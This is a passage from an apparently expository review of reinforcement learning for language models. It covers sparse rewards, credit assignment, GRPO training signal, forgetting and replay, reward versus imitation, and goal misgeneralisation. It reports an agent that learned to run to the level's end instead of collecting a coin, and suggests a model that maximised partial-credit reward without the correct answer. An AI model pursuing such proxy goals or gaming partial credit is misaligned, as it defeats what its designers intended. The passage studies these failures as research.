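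With the random repeats switched on, Go-Explore averaged 43,791 points, compared with 11,618 for the best earlier algorithm and 4,753 for an average human. When the archive also recorded the player's room, position, level and keys, the average rose to 1.7 million, above the human record of 1.2 million. The game's rewards had not changed, so most of the earlier difficulty must have been in finding them.

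Go-Explore also worked on a simulated robot arm that earned a reward only for putting an object on the right shelf. Its final policies succeeded in 99% of trials, while PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, found no reward in a billion frames. Both Go-Explore results relied on returning the simulator to saved states, which isn't possible in the real world.

### Which action earned the reward?

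Karpathy's complaint about rewarding wrong steps applies whenever every token in an attempt gets the same advantage. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar complaint.

A small example shows how noisy the resulting update is. Suppose an attempt consists of 10,001 choices, each between two equally likely options, and only the first choice affects whether the attempt succeeds. With a baseline of 0.5, the advantage is +0.5 for a success and −0.5 for a failure. Give each choice its own adjustable score, so that the gradient of its log probability is +0.5 for one option and −0.5 for the other. For the first choice, the product of advantage and gradient is always 0.25 in the right direction, because a success pushes towards the right option and a failure pushes away from the wrong one. For each of the other choices, the product is +0.25 or −0.25 at random. Together,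 these 10,000 random pushes have a length of 0.25 × √10,000 = 25, which is a hundred times the length of the useful push.

Averaging over several attempts divides the noise by the square root of the number of attempts. In this example, it takes 10,000 attempts to reduce the noise to the size of the useful push, but with only 100 irrelevant choices it would take 100 attempts. Each choice here has its own score, so the noise is spread across many scores and has little effect on any one of them. But in a language model, the same weights affect every token, so the random pushes interfere with each other.

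Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, proved a general version. Their noise scale is the variance of the update from one attempt, divided by the squared length of the average update. In the example above it is 10,000. For a reward between 0 and 1 that arrives only at the end of H actions, they show that:

noise scale ≤ CH / m² − 1

Here the average squared length of one action's log-probability gradient is at most C, and the length of the true gradient is at least *m*. If neither C nor *m* depends on H, the limit rises in proportion to the length of the episode.

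They checked this on two simulated control tasks, with episodes of 5, 25 or 200 actions and a reward only at the end. When episodes were 200 actions long instead of 5, or 40 times as long, the noise scale was 41 times as large for a swinging pendulum (533 instead of 13) and 28 times as large for a running robot (4,032 instead of 144).

When rewards arrive throughout an episode, a standard way to reduce the noise is to credit each action only with the rewards that come after it. *Sample Efficient Policy Gradient Methods with Recursive Variance Reduction* (2019) cites proofs that this stops the variance from growing with episode length. The method doesn't help when the only reward comes at the end, because that reward comes after every action.

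Wei and colleagues also trained a language model, Qwen3.5-4B, on tasks in a computer terminal. An attempt could take up to 64 turns, and hidden tests decided the reward at the end. They compared GRPO with a version of PPO, whose critic estimates the chance of success at each point in an attempt. PPO led by up to 5.9 points with batches of 128 or 512 attempts, but the methods tied at 2,048. This is consistent with noise holding GRPO back, since a larger batch averages it out. The evidence is limited because they trained each version only once and let the critic see the hidden tests.

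### When every attempt gets the same score

GRPO learns nothing from a group in which all the attempts succeed or all fail. For a pass rate *p* and a group of G attempts, the probability of this is:

(1 − p)^G + p^G

The first term is the chance that every attempt in the group fails, and the second is the chance that every attempt succeeds. The table shows how often a group provides no training signal.

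| Pass rate | Group of 8 | Group of 16 | Group of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 99% | 98% | 94% |
| 0.01 | 92% | 85% | 53% |
| 0.1 | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.8% | 0.003% | almost never |
| 0.95 | 66% | 44% | 4% |

At a pass rate of 0.001, 98% of groups of 16 attempts contain no success. At a pass rate of 0.95, 44% of groups contain no failure, so a learner also wastes many attempts on a problem it has nearly mastered.

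In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) applied the formula to 215,608 maths problems that Llama-3.1-8B had attempted 64 times each. They found that 44% of groups of eight and 32% of groups of 16 would provide no training signal. The model had failed every attempt on 4% of the problems and succeeded every time on 7%. Many groups are also wasted in real training. In *Where Groups Split*, Ellison, Ruiz and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen3 models on randomly chosen maths and logic problems, and only 37–53% of their groups of eight contained both a success and a failure.

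Among groups with both successes and failures, evenly split ones produce the largest updates. Bay and Yearick show that if k of G attempts succeed, the GRPO update equals √(k(G − k))/G times the difference between the average gradient of the successful attempts and that of the failed ones. In a group of 16, this factor is 0.5 for eight successes and 0.24 for one, so a single success still gives about half the weight of an even split, provided the model finds it.

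### Choosing problems the learner can sometimes solve

One remedy is to discard groups whose attempts all succeed or all fail. The training system in *DAPO* (2025) keeps drawing new problems until it has a full batch of mixed groups. It reaches the same performance in fewer training steps, but the step count excludes the discarded attempts, which can be numerous. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) calculates that getting both a success and a failure on one problem takes 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1 attempts on average, where p is the pass rate. That is 3 attempts at a pass rate of 0.5, about 10 at 0.1 and about 1,000 at 0.001. Discarding also does nothing for the hardest problems. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) criticises DAPO for concentrating training on a narrow band of moderately difficult problems, and gives harder problems more attempts instead.

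Many researchers aim for that middle band. In *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025) kept only problems whose pass rate over 16 attempts fell within set limits. Compared with plain GRPO, this raised average accuracy on five maths tests by 4.2 points for a 3-billion-parameter model and 4.5 points for a 7-billion-parameter one.

The paper's theoretical argument is weaker than its results. The argument is that the distance between the starting policy and the best one is at least p(1 − p)/2β², where p is the pass rate and β is the strength of a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. This lower bound peaks at a pass rate of 0.5. But the paper's exact expression gives a distance of 0.120 at p = 0.5 and β = 1, which is below the claimed minimum of 0.125. With a weaker penalty of β = 0.1, the exact distance is largest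 at a pass rate of about 0.1. Hard problems may therefore offer the most room for improvement in the long run, even though problems of middling difficulty give more usable groups now.

In experiments, problems of medium difficulty still work best for the next update. *Can Prompt Difficulty be Online Predicted for Accelerating RL Finetuning* (2025) describes a system that predicts the model's pass rate on each problem and picks problems near a target rate. A target of 0.5 worked better than 0.3, which brought in too many problems the model could not solve, or 0.7, which filled the batches with problems it always solved.

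Problems of middling difficulty become easier as the model improves, which is the reason for a curriculum, a planned progression from easier to harder problems. The report on the Chinese model *GLM-4.5* (2025) shows performance levelling off when training stayed with moderate problems, so the model's developers added a harder second stage. But in the programming experiments of *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation* (2026), the differences between curricula were not always significant. Better selection can also bring only a small gain in accuracy. Ellison and colleagues used a short trial run to predict which maths problems would yield mixed groups later. For the smaller model, the share of mixed groups rose from 46% to 61%, but accuracy rose only from 37.7% to 39.5%.

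A curriculum does not always help a model solve the hardest problems either. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) tracked 1,948 training problems over three rounds with Qwen2.5-7B. The number of easy problems rose from 24 to 736, but the number that the model failed in all 256 attempts fell only from 61 to 51. With an instruction-tuned version, that number fell further, from 113 to 41 after one round.

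For problems like these, researchers have returned to Salimans and Chen's idea of a better starting point. *POPE* (2026) gives the model the opening of a human-written solution and lets it write the rest, and finds that what the model learns this way carries over to attempts without an opening. On hard MATH problems, *Off-Context GRPO* (2026) measured an average reward of 0.091 with no opening and 0.790 with the longest one.

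### When the target behaviour starts out rare

Another option is to give failed attempts different scores, so that the learner can tell a near miss from a hopeless try. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues tested this in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), using two tasks where they could measure how often a model already succeeded.

The first task was to produce a 14-word line from the film *Forrest Gump*. The sparse reward was 1, minus a deduction for extra text, if the output contained the line, and 0 otherwise. The dense reward was 1 − *D*/*n*, where *D* is the number of single-character changes needed to turn the output into the line and *n* is the length of the longer of the two.

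The second task was a single problem from the 2025 AIME that asks how many pairs of whole numbers between −100 and 100 satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The sparse reward was 1 for the correct answer, 117. For the dense reward, a second language model checked each attempt for five milestones, worth 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25. The answer 118, which comes from counting (0, 0) twice, earned 0.6, and the correct answer earned 1. Attempts lost points for repeating the same reasoning or leaving out the final answer box.

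Each dense reward was still a single number for the whole attempt, so it didn't show which tokens had helped. (A later section covers rewards for individual steps.) The table shows how often each model succeeded before and after training.

| Model and task | Before | Sparse reward | Dense reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B, film line | 3.5% | 99.9% | over 98% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, film line | 0.48% | 10.0% | 48.8% |
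| Qwen2-1.5B, film line | 0.31% | 0.71% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, film line | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, AIME problem | 3.9% | 10.2% | 92.2% |

On the film line, the sparse reward worked only for the model that already succeeded 3.5% of the time, and that model made no progress for about 40 training steps. Clay and colleagues trained some models on the line beforehand, which raised their starting success rates to between 8% and 43%. All of these models then reached at least 92% with the sparse reward.

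A low starting rate doesn't fully explain the result on the AIME problem. The model started at 3.9%, slightly higher than Qwen2-7B on the film line, but training on the sparse reward raised its success rate only to 10.2%. At that starting rate, nearly half of all groups of 16 would contain a success, so the model probably received some rewards. Credit assignment may be part of why it improved so little, since a worked solution has many more tokens than a 14-word line, but the two models also differ.

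The dense reward raised the AIME model to 92.2%, but someone had to know the solution to define the milestones, and the experiment trained and tested the model on the same single problem. Partial credit can also reward the wrong behavior. When Qwen3-1.7B had already trained on the film line, it produced exact copies less often with the dense reward than with the sparse one, probably because a near copy earned almost the full reward.

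Clay and colleagues conclude that a sufficiently dense and accurate reward can teach behaviours with "vanishing support" in the original model. Their results support a narrower claim, because every model that benefited already succeeded at least 0.3% of the time before training. Qwen3-8B never produced the film line in 10,000 samples before training, and it did not learn to produce it with either reward.

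Clay and colleagues also trained versions of the models to avoid the target, and these never succeeded with either reward. On the AIME problem, the dense reward raised such a model's average reward to about 0.6, which they take as a sign that it was relearning the intermediate steps. But an attempt also earns 0.6 for answering 118, or for reaching all five milestones with a wrong answer. The model may just have learned to get the highest reward available without giving the answer it had been trained to avoid.

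## Must a behaviour keep being rewarded for the learner to keep it?

The second objection to reward is that learners lose what it teaches unless the rewards continue. But learners can lose skills in three ways: a behaviour may stop because it is no longer rewarded, training on something else may overwrite it, or reward training may damage knowledge the learner already had.

Psychologists call it extinction when a behaviour stops because it is no longer rewarded. A rat that has learned to press a lever for food presses less and less once the food stops coming. If the food returns, the rat usually relearns the habit faster than it first learned it, so some memory must have survived. Extinction depends on the rat pressing the lever and getting nothing. A rat kept away from the lever for the same length of time will usually start pressing again when it gets back.

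Unlike the rat, a model trained by policy gradient can keep a behaviour after the reward stops. Suppose a model solves a problem 95% of the time, and then the grader breaks and scores every attempt 0. GRPO doesn't change the model, because every attempt in a group gets the same score. A learner that still uses 0.95 as its baseline does change its weights, but the changes cancel on average. Each time it samples its usual answer, the update makes that answer slightly less likely. The update is much larger when it samples a rare answer, but that happens much less often.

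Other reward learners do show extinction. For example, a learner might store an estimate of each action's value and move it a tenth of the way towards each new reward. After 20 unrewarded tries, an estimate of 1 falls to 0.12. Unlike the rat, this learner would then need almost as many rewards to relearn the action as it needed the first time.

A behaviour can survive without further reward. A language model in ordinary use receives no rewards, and it keeps its skills because its weights stay fixed once training ends. The model could lose those skills if it is trained further.

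### How new training overwrites an old skill

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of an earlier ability when a network trains on something else. It happens because the network uses the same weights for many purposes. Suppose a network outputs u + s on task A and v + s on task B, so both tasks share the weight s. The correct output is 1 on task A and −1 on task B. All three weights start at 0, and training splits each correction equally between the two weights in use.

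Training on A gives u = s = 0.5. Training on B then lowers B's output from 0.5 to −1, which gives v = −0.75 and s = −0.25. The output on A has now fallen from 1 to 0.25, though the target for A has not changed. The two tasks are compatible, since u = 1, s = 0 and v = −1 solves both. If training keeps alternating between them, the damage halves at each switch and the weights approach that solution.

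Rolnick, Ahuja and colleagues (2018), in *Experience Replay for Continual Learning*, distinguish this kind of forgetting from interference, where two tasks conflict. An example of forgetting is learning to drive and then not driving for years, while an example of interference is learning to drive on the left and on the right at the same time.

Reward learners are especially prone to forgetting because they produce their own training data. A set of labelled photographs still contains cats after the network starts training on planes, and researchers can mix the two kinds of photograph. But once a policy stops taking an action, that action disappears from its data, and no reward can strengthen it until the policy happens to take it again.

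### Replaying old experience

The standard remedy is replay: storing old experience and continuing to train on it. Rolnick and colleagues tested a version called CLEAR on three tasks in a simulated 3D world. Half of each training batch was new experience and half came from storage. Older versions of the policy had produced the stored half, so CLEAR corrected for the difference between their action probabilities and those of the current policy. It also penalised the network for departing from its earlier behaviour in those situations.

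The table gives the average score over the whole of training, so it counts every dip along the way.

| Training | Finding objects | Collecting objects | Keys and doors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate network for each task | 29.2 | 8.8 | 19.9 |
| All tasks at once | 32.4 | 8.8 | 20.6 |
| Tasks in turn, without replay | 18.0 | 5.0 | 10.9 |
| Tasks in turn, with CLEAR | 31.4 | 8.0 | 18.1 |

One network learned all three tasks together as well as three networks learned them separately, so the low scores in the third row come from forgetting, not interference. CLEAR prevented most of this forgetting. It worked about as well with a store one-tenth the size, and it learned a fourth task just as well late in training as early on.

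In *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues (2026) trained agents to park a simulated car in perpendicular spaces, then in spaces at 25° and 50°, and finally in parallel spaces, with 500,000 steps for each. They compared PPO, which discards its data after each round of updates, with SAC, which stores its last million steps and keeps learning from them. A third agent, Drama, trained PPO inside a learned simulation of the car park.

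PPO and Drama lost most of their skill at perpendicular parking as soon as the angle changed. SAC kept its skill until about step 1.25 million. By then half of the perpendicular data had dropped out of its store, and the other half made up only a quarter of the store. SAC differs from PPO in other ways, but the timing suggests that the stored data explains its better memory. When the researchers mixed the four tasks at random, all three agents did about as well as agents trained on each task separately.

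They also tried elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks and stores no old experience. Without EWC, PPO's success rate on an earlier task fell by an average of 90 percentage points between the end of training on that task and the end of the whole run. With the best EWC setting, it fell by 76 points.

### Forgetting on a fixed set of problems

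In the parking test the researchers changed the task. Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026) show in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* that a language model can forget even when its set of training problems stays the same. They call this forgetting endogenous because it comes from the learner's own progress.

Once a model has mastered a problem, that problem almost stops producing updates. At a pass rate of 0.99, about 85% of groups of 16 attempts contain no failure, and those groups produce no update. Updates from other problems keep changing the shared weights, so the pass rate on the mastered problem can drift down. If the rate is 0.9 when the problem is next drawn, about 81% of groups contain both successes and failures and the model can relearn the problem, but if it has fallen to 0.001, successes are so rare that the model will probably never recover it. The maths runs drew 64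 problems at a time from about 53,000, so any one problem came up only about once in 830 updates.

Average accuracy hides this, because gains on some problems cover up losses on others. Shen and colleagues therefore tracked each test problem separately. Let m(t) be the pass rate on a problem at checkpoint *t*, and m*(t) the best pass rate on it so far. They split the progress since the start of training into two parts and averaged each over all the problems:

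m(t) − m(0) = [m*(t) − m(0)] − [m*(t) − m(t)]

The first bracket is the attained gain and the second is the unrecovered loss. Because a lucky sample can look like a peak, the researchers used half of the attempts to choose the best checkpoint and the other half to score it. Training Qwen3-8B-Base on maths problems raised its average pass rate from 23.7% to 34.4%. The attained gain was 28.2 percentage points and the unrecovered loss was 17.5, so the model had lost more than 60% of what it had gained at its best. Only 6.5% of the problems improved without a detectable setback.

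To test whether the changing data caused the forgetting, the researchers saved the successful attempts from reward-training runs and trained fresh copies of the starting model to imitate them. One copy was trained on the attempts in their original order and another on them shuffled. The original order produced more unrecovered loss in all six combinations of model and task. For Llama3.2-3B-Instruct on programming, the unrecovered loss was 12.4 points and final accuracy was 53.2% with the original order, compared with 4.3 points and 57.0% when shuffled.

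The lack of updates from mastered problems can't fully explain the forgetting. The attempts in the first comparison came only from groups that had produced an update, so the researchers repeated it with successes from groups that had no failures added. The original order still led to more forgetting. The model's solutions also change as it improves, and later ones can displace earlier ones even if every problem keeps supplying data.

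### What replaying past successes changed

Shen and colleagues couldn't shuffle attempts that the model hadn't made yet, so they used replay. They stored each successful attempt and added a small training term that made the model more likely to produce it again. The term favoured problems the model had recently done badly on, with a waiting period so that the same few didn't come up constantly. The table shows accuracy on test problems for five of the eight combinations they tried. Knights and knaves is a logic puzzle about who is lying, and in letter sums each letter stands for a digit.

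| Model and task | One attempt: before | Standard | Replay | Any of 64 attempts: before | Standard | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, knights and knaves | 6.5% | 93.4% | 96.6% | 76.4% | 98.0% | 100.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, letter sums | 0.4% | 31.8% | 58.6% | 22.4% | 31.8% | 59.4% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, maths | 23.7% | 34.4% | 41.3% | 77.3% | 68.8% | 75.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base, programming | 32.2% | 63.0% | 65.2% | 84.8% | 70.3% | 83.7% |
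| Llama3.2-3B-Instruct, programming | 23.8% | 60.5% | 59.6% | 80.8% | 69.8% | 77.9% |

Replay reduced unrecovered loss in seven of the eight combinations. For the 8-billion-parameter maths model, it fell from 17.5 points to 4.5. In maths and programming, standard training also left the models able to solve fewer problems in 64 attempts than they could before reward training (right-hand columns), and replay restored most of the difference.

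The largest improvement came on letter sums, where standard training stopped making progress within about 150 steps. By the end, the model solved the same share of puzzles in one attempt as in 64. It must have solved nearly a third of them every time and the rest never, so no group of attempts contained both successes and failures to learn from. The unrecovered loss was only 0.2 points, because the model had rarely solved the puzzles it stopped solving. Replay seems to have helped here mainly by preserving rare successes until the model could build on them.

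One variant stored only the rewards. Its baseline was the average of up to 128 past rewards for the same problem, so the model could still learn from a group in which every attempt failed. This worked better than standard training, but the model forgot more than it did with replay, because training on past rewards can make a wrong answer less likely without bringing back the right one.

Replay also allowed larger updates. With standard training, maths performance collapsed at learning rates of 3 × 10⁻⁶ and above, while training with replay stayed stable at 6 × 10⁻⁶.

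The model had to keep practising its old solutions to retain them, but this took no new rewards because the stored attempts had already passed the grader. These experiments used models with no more than 8 billion parameters, and a larger model might have more room to keep its skills separate. On the training problems, forgetting was substantial in maths but small in programming.

### Does reward training do less damage than imitation?

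Losing general abilities from pretraining is a separate problem from losing a recently learned solution. Two studies found that reward training harms these general abilities much less than supervised training on written answers does.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) used either reward or imitation to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on one new task at a time (maths, chemistry questions or using software tools), then tested it on unrelated benchmarks. They also trained a robot model to pick up a can and checked whether it could still open and close drawers. Because a model that learns less also forgets less, they trained dozens of models with different settings and compared those that did equally well on the new task. The older abilities hardly changed with reward training but fell with imitation, most sharply when the new task was maths.

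In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in four Llama and Qwen models. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in percentage points. The drop is the average fall in accuracy on tasks outside the training, including mathematics and safety tests, so a negative drop is an improvement.

| New task | Imitation: gain | Imitation: drop elsewhere | GRPO: gain | GRPO: drop elsewhere |
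|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, imitation cost between 5.6 and 29.2 points elsewhere, and GRPO never cost more than 0.2.

Both teams traced the difference to on-policy data, meaning attempts written by the current version of the model. Shenfeld and colleagues found that a model trained to imitate only its own fresh successes forgot roughly as little as one trained with GRPO. A model that did learn from failures, but used answers collected in advance from other models, forgot roughly as much as one trained by ordinary imitation. Chen and colleagues found that the answers needn't be completely fresh. Collecting new ones at the start of each pass through the data was enough to keep forgetting mild, but imitating answers the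 model had written before training began still caused severe forgetting.

Shenfeld and colleagues explain this by how far training moves the model. They measure the distance with the KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to the same outputs:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log₂ [P(y)/Q(y)]

Suppose a model sees a handwritten 4, and any even digit counts as a correct answer. The model starts with probability 0.6 on "4", 0.2 on "8" and 0.2 on odd digits. An idealised reward learner drops the wrong answers and rescales the right ones to 0.75 and 0.25, which puts it 0.32 bits from its starting point. A learner that instead imitates a teacher who always writes "8" ends up 2.3 bits away. Both learners are now always right, but the imitator has changed much more. Real policy gradients shift slightly more probability towards the more common answer, so they only approximate this rescaling.

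In a small experiment based on this digit task, the KL divergence between the original and the trained network accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 71% for the language models. When the researchers chose labels for the digit task that kept the network as close as possible to its starting point, networks trained by imitation forgot even less than those trained by reward, which shows that reward itself isn't what reduces forgetting. However, Chen and colleagues report that the link between KL divergence and forgetting did not always hold in their experiments.

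### Forgetting across a sequence of tasks

In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier tests made reward training look less prone to forgetting than it is. Some used old datasets that the model might have seen in pretraining, and others used a narrow range of tasks. Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL models, which take images and text, on five recent datasets in sequence. They chose datasets on which the models initially did poorly, covering medical images, navigation, geometry, visual puzzles and financial charts.

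With GRPO, the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 59.3% when tested on each task right after learning it and 48.5% at the end of the sequence. With imitation, the average fell from 62.8% to 40.3%. These averages include the last task, which the model had no time to forget. Over the four earlier tasks, the loss averaged 13.6 points with GRPO and 28.1 with imitation.

General abilities also declined. The original model averaged 59.5% across 11 standard benchmarks, compared with 53.1% after GRPO and 44.9% after imitation. GRPO raised one visual maths score from 56.9% to 65.1% but cut accuracy on questions about real-world photographs from 68.2% to 47.6%.

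The next table compares the studies by the kind of loss they measured. None of them tested extinction, because the rewards for the current task never stopped.

| Study | Training | Loss measured | Change with reward training | Change with imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shenfeld and colleagues | One new task | Damage to earlier knowledge | Almost none | Substantial fall |
| Chen and colleagues (Llama 8B, general knowledge) | One new task | Damage to earlier knowledge | +0.2 points | −38.5 points |
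| Luo and colleagues | Five tasks in sequence | Overwriting of the first four tasks | −13.6 points | −28.1 points |
| Luo and colleagues | Five tasks in sequence | Damage to earlier knowledge | −6.4 points | −14.6 points |
| Shen and colleagues (8B, maths) | One fixed set of problems | Overwriting within a subject | −17.5 points from each problem's peak | Not compared |

The results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Wherever researchers compared the two methods, reward training did less damage. Researchers disagree about whether that damage is small enough to ignore, and the answer seems to depend on how much training follows. A loss of 6.4 points over five tasks is about 1.3 points per task if it builds up evenly, which would be hard to notice in a study of one task. Newly learned skills also seem more fragile than general abilities that pretraining has reinforced in many ways.

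A learner can benefit from both on-policy data, which limits how much each update disturbs what it has already learned, and replay, which repairs the disturbance. The parking results are therefore consistent with the case for on-policy data, even though PPO learns on-policy and forgot before SAC did. SAC replayed its own earlier attempts at the task it was at risk of forgetting, whereas the imitation data in the language-model studies came from other models and covered only the new task.

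Luo and colleagues question one common safeguard, a penalty on KL divergence from an earlier version of the model. GRPO usually measures this on the current task, but the model needs protection on its old ones. They prove that the loss of average reward on an old task is at most:

B × √(H × D / 2)

Here B is the range of possible rewards, H is the maximum number of tokens in an answer, and D is the average KL divergence per token on the old task, measured with natural logarithms. The bound identifies the right quantity to control but is very loose. For a pass/fail reward and answers of up to 1,000 tokens, it guarantees nothing once D reaches 0.002. In the experiments, the usual penalty raised the 4-billion-parameter model's final average from 48.5% to 52.2%, but the gain wasn't consistent across model sizes.

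Their own method, CPO, stores no old data. After each task, it finds the weights that changed most and penalizes later changes to them. With CPO, the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 69.7% immediately after each task and 67.3% at the end. With a squared penalty instead, which barely discourages small changes, the final average was 57.4%, not far above the 55.9% of the best standard method. EWC also uses a squared penalty, which may partly explain why it helped so little with parking.

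### Is forgetting curable?

Some forgotten abilities may partly remain, like the rat's habit. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that a little retraining can restore them. Richard Sutton goes further and calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" in *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 Sequoia Capital interview with him and the co-founder of his new company.

Sutton's proposed fix starts by giving every weight its own step size, which the network learns along with the weights. Most step sizes would be tiny, so a new example would change only a few weights and leave the rest of the network's knowledge intact. Javed adds that developers would have to train a new language model from scratch rather than simply apply this to an existing one, because the model has to learn how to learn while it learns facts and skills.

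The second part is continual backpropagation, which keeps resetting a few little-used units to new random values. Ordinary training then develops the units that prove useful. Without these resets, a network gets random weights only at the start, and Sutton argues that training gradually uses up the variety they provide.

The published evidence for this method concerns a different problem, loss of plasticity, in which a network becomes worse at learning anything new. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, including Sutton, found that standard networks trained on one task after another eventually learned no better than a shallow network. An earlier version, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), used a sequence of thousands of image-recognition tasks and reported that continual backpropagation solved the problem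 there and in a preliminary reinforcement learning test. The parking agents may have had a related difficulty, since when they started with parallel parking, which they never learned well, they also did worse on the easier spaces that followed.

A network can stay quick to learn and still forget. Resetting units could make forgetting worse, because a unit that contributes little to the current task may hold part of an old skill. In Sutton's proposal, the separate step sizes are the part meant to address forgetting. In the interview, he describes combining them with continual backpropagation as work for the next couple of years.

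## Can abstract concepts be learned from reward?

A learner can pick up a behaviour quickly and keep it permanently, yet learn something narrower than its teacher intended. The third charge against reward is that this is likely to happen when the lesson is an abstract concept.

An abstract concept groups cases by a relation or a principle rather than by appearance. Two apples and two triangles are both examples of "same", even though apples look nothing like triangles. "Fair" covers splitting a bill equally among friends as well as giving the bigger portion to the hungrier child. A teacher who can only give rewards faces two obstacles. The learner has a great many concepts to choose from, and some of them earn exactly the same rewards.

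### How many rewards does it take to pick out a rule?

Suppose objects have 20 yes-or-no features, such as red, round and heavy, and a rule can require, forbid or ignore each one. That makes 3²⁰ possible rules, or about 3.5 billion. A yes-or-no reward can at best halve the number of rules that still fit, so the learner needs at least 32 rewards to be sure of finding the right rule. A person who knows the rule can state it in one sentence, such as "red and heavy, but not round".

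Thirty-two is a best case, because most guesses fail. Suppose the learner picks an object and gets a reward if it fits the rule. If all rules are equally likely, the average rule mentions about 13 of the 20 features, and a random object has a 1 in 8,192 chance of fitting a 13-feature rule. After the first success, the learner can change one feature of that object at a time. If the altered object still fits, the rule ignores that feature, and if it doesn't, the feature matters. Twenty more tries identify the whole rule. Nearly all the tries are spent finding one object that fits, and a teacher who can point to one makes them unnecessary.

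The number of rewards needed also depends on the learner's assumptions. If it assumes that the rule mentions exactly two features, only 760 rules are possible, and ten well-chosen rewards could be enough. A sentence that picks one rule out of 3.5 billion has to carry as much information as the rewards would, but it arrives all at once. It works because the listener already knows what "red" and "heavy" mean.

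### When two concepts earn the same reward

Extra rewards don't help an agent tell two concepts apart if they agree on every training case. The standard demonstration uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent with PPO, giving it a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. The coin was always at the right-hand end, so "get the coin" and "go to the end" earned identical rewards. When they moved the coin to a random place, the agent still dodged the obstacles and ran to the end, generally ignoring the coin.

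They call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal, whereas an agent that fell into the lava would have lost its skills. To tell the two failures apart, they ask whether pursuit of some goal explains the agent's path better than a fixed habit of movement does. In a small grid world, this test put the probability of being goal-directed at over 99.9% for a policy that walked to where the goal used to be, and at 7% for a policy that had only memorised a sequence of moves.

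The agent's choice between equally rewarded concepts depends on which is easier for it to learn. In one maze, the target was a yellow diagonal line. When the agent then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it went for the gem 89% of the time, although the rewards had not favoured colour over shape.

In another maze, the agent earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory display. Langosco and colleagues suggest that keys became the goal partly because the agent came across them more often than it earned rewards.

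Even two parts of the same agent can learn different substitutes. In CoinRun, PPO's critic, which predicts future reward, gave high values to scenes at the end wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. When the researchers made the wall passable, the agent continued through it all 114 times it got there. If the policy had learned the same thing as the critic, the agent would have stopped at the wall.

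Two later replications support the main result. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.1% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.5%, since a character crossing the level often runs into the coin by accident. The paper attributes the small difference to the trained agent being better at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) also found that the agent typically ignored a coin in the middle of the level, but that agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level could find coins anywhere.

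Langosco and colleagues got a large improvement by placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels. An agent that ignores coins hits them by accident about half the time, so it would miss only about 1% of the available reward there, but that was enough to shift the agent towards the right concept. Variety didn't always work so well. In a maze with the target near the top right corner, the agent kept heading for the corner until the researchers spread the target over quite a large area.

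The same ambiguity can arise when an agent learns from demonstrations. An agent trained to copy an expert's moves in the same CoinRun levels would also have seen only journeys to the right-hand end. The ambiguity comes from the choice of training cases, and adding cases that distinguish the two concepts would resolve it. But a designer who doesn't foresee the confusion won't know which cases to add. The CoinRun levels already varied in every respect except the coin's position.

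### How do animals learn "same" and "different"?

Animals can't be told a rule, so experiments with them are a good test of what reward can teach by itself. Jeffrey Katz, Anthony Wright and colleagues taught pigeons and monkeys to compare two pictures. The animal touched a picture at the top of a screen, then earned food by choosing the picture below it if the two matched or a white rectangle if they didn't.

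In a 2006 study, Katz and Wright rewarded pigeons for correctly judging whether two pictures were the same. Training began with eight pictures, which make 64 possible pairs. An animal with no notion of sameness could memorise the 64 answers and collect every reward. The pigeons seem to have done this, because they scored only 51.3% on new pictures, where guessing would score 50%. The researchers then kept doubling the number of pictures. After training with 1,024, the pigeons scored 84.6% on pictures they had never seen, about as well as on familiar ones.

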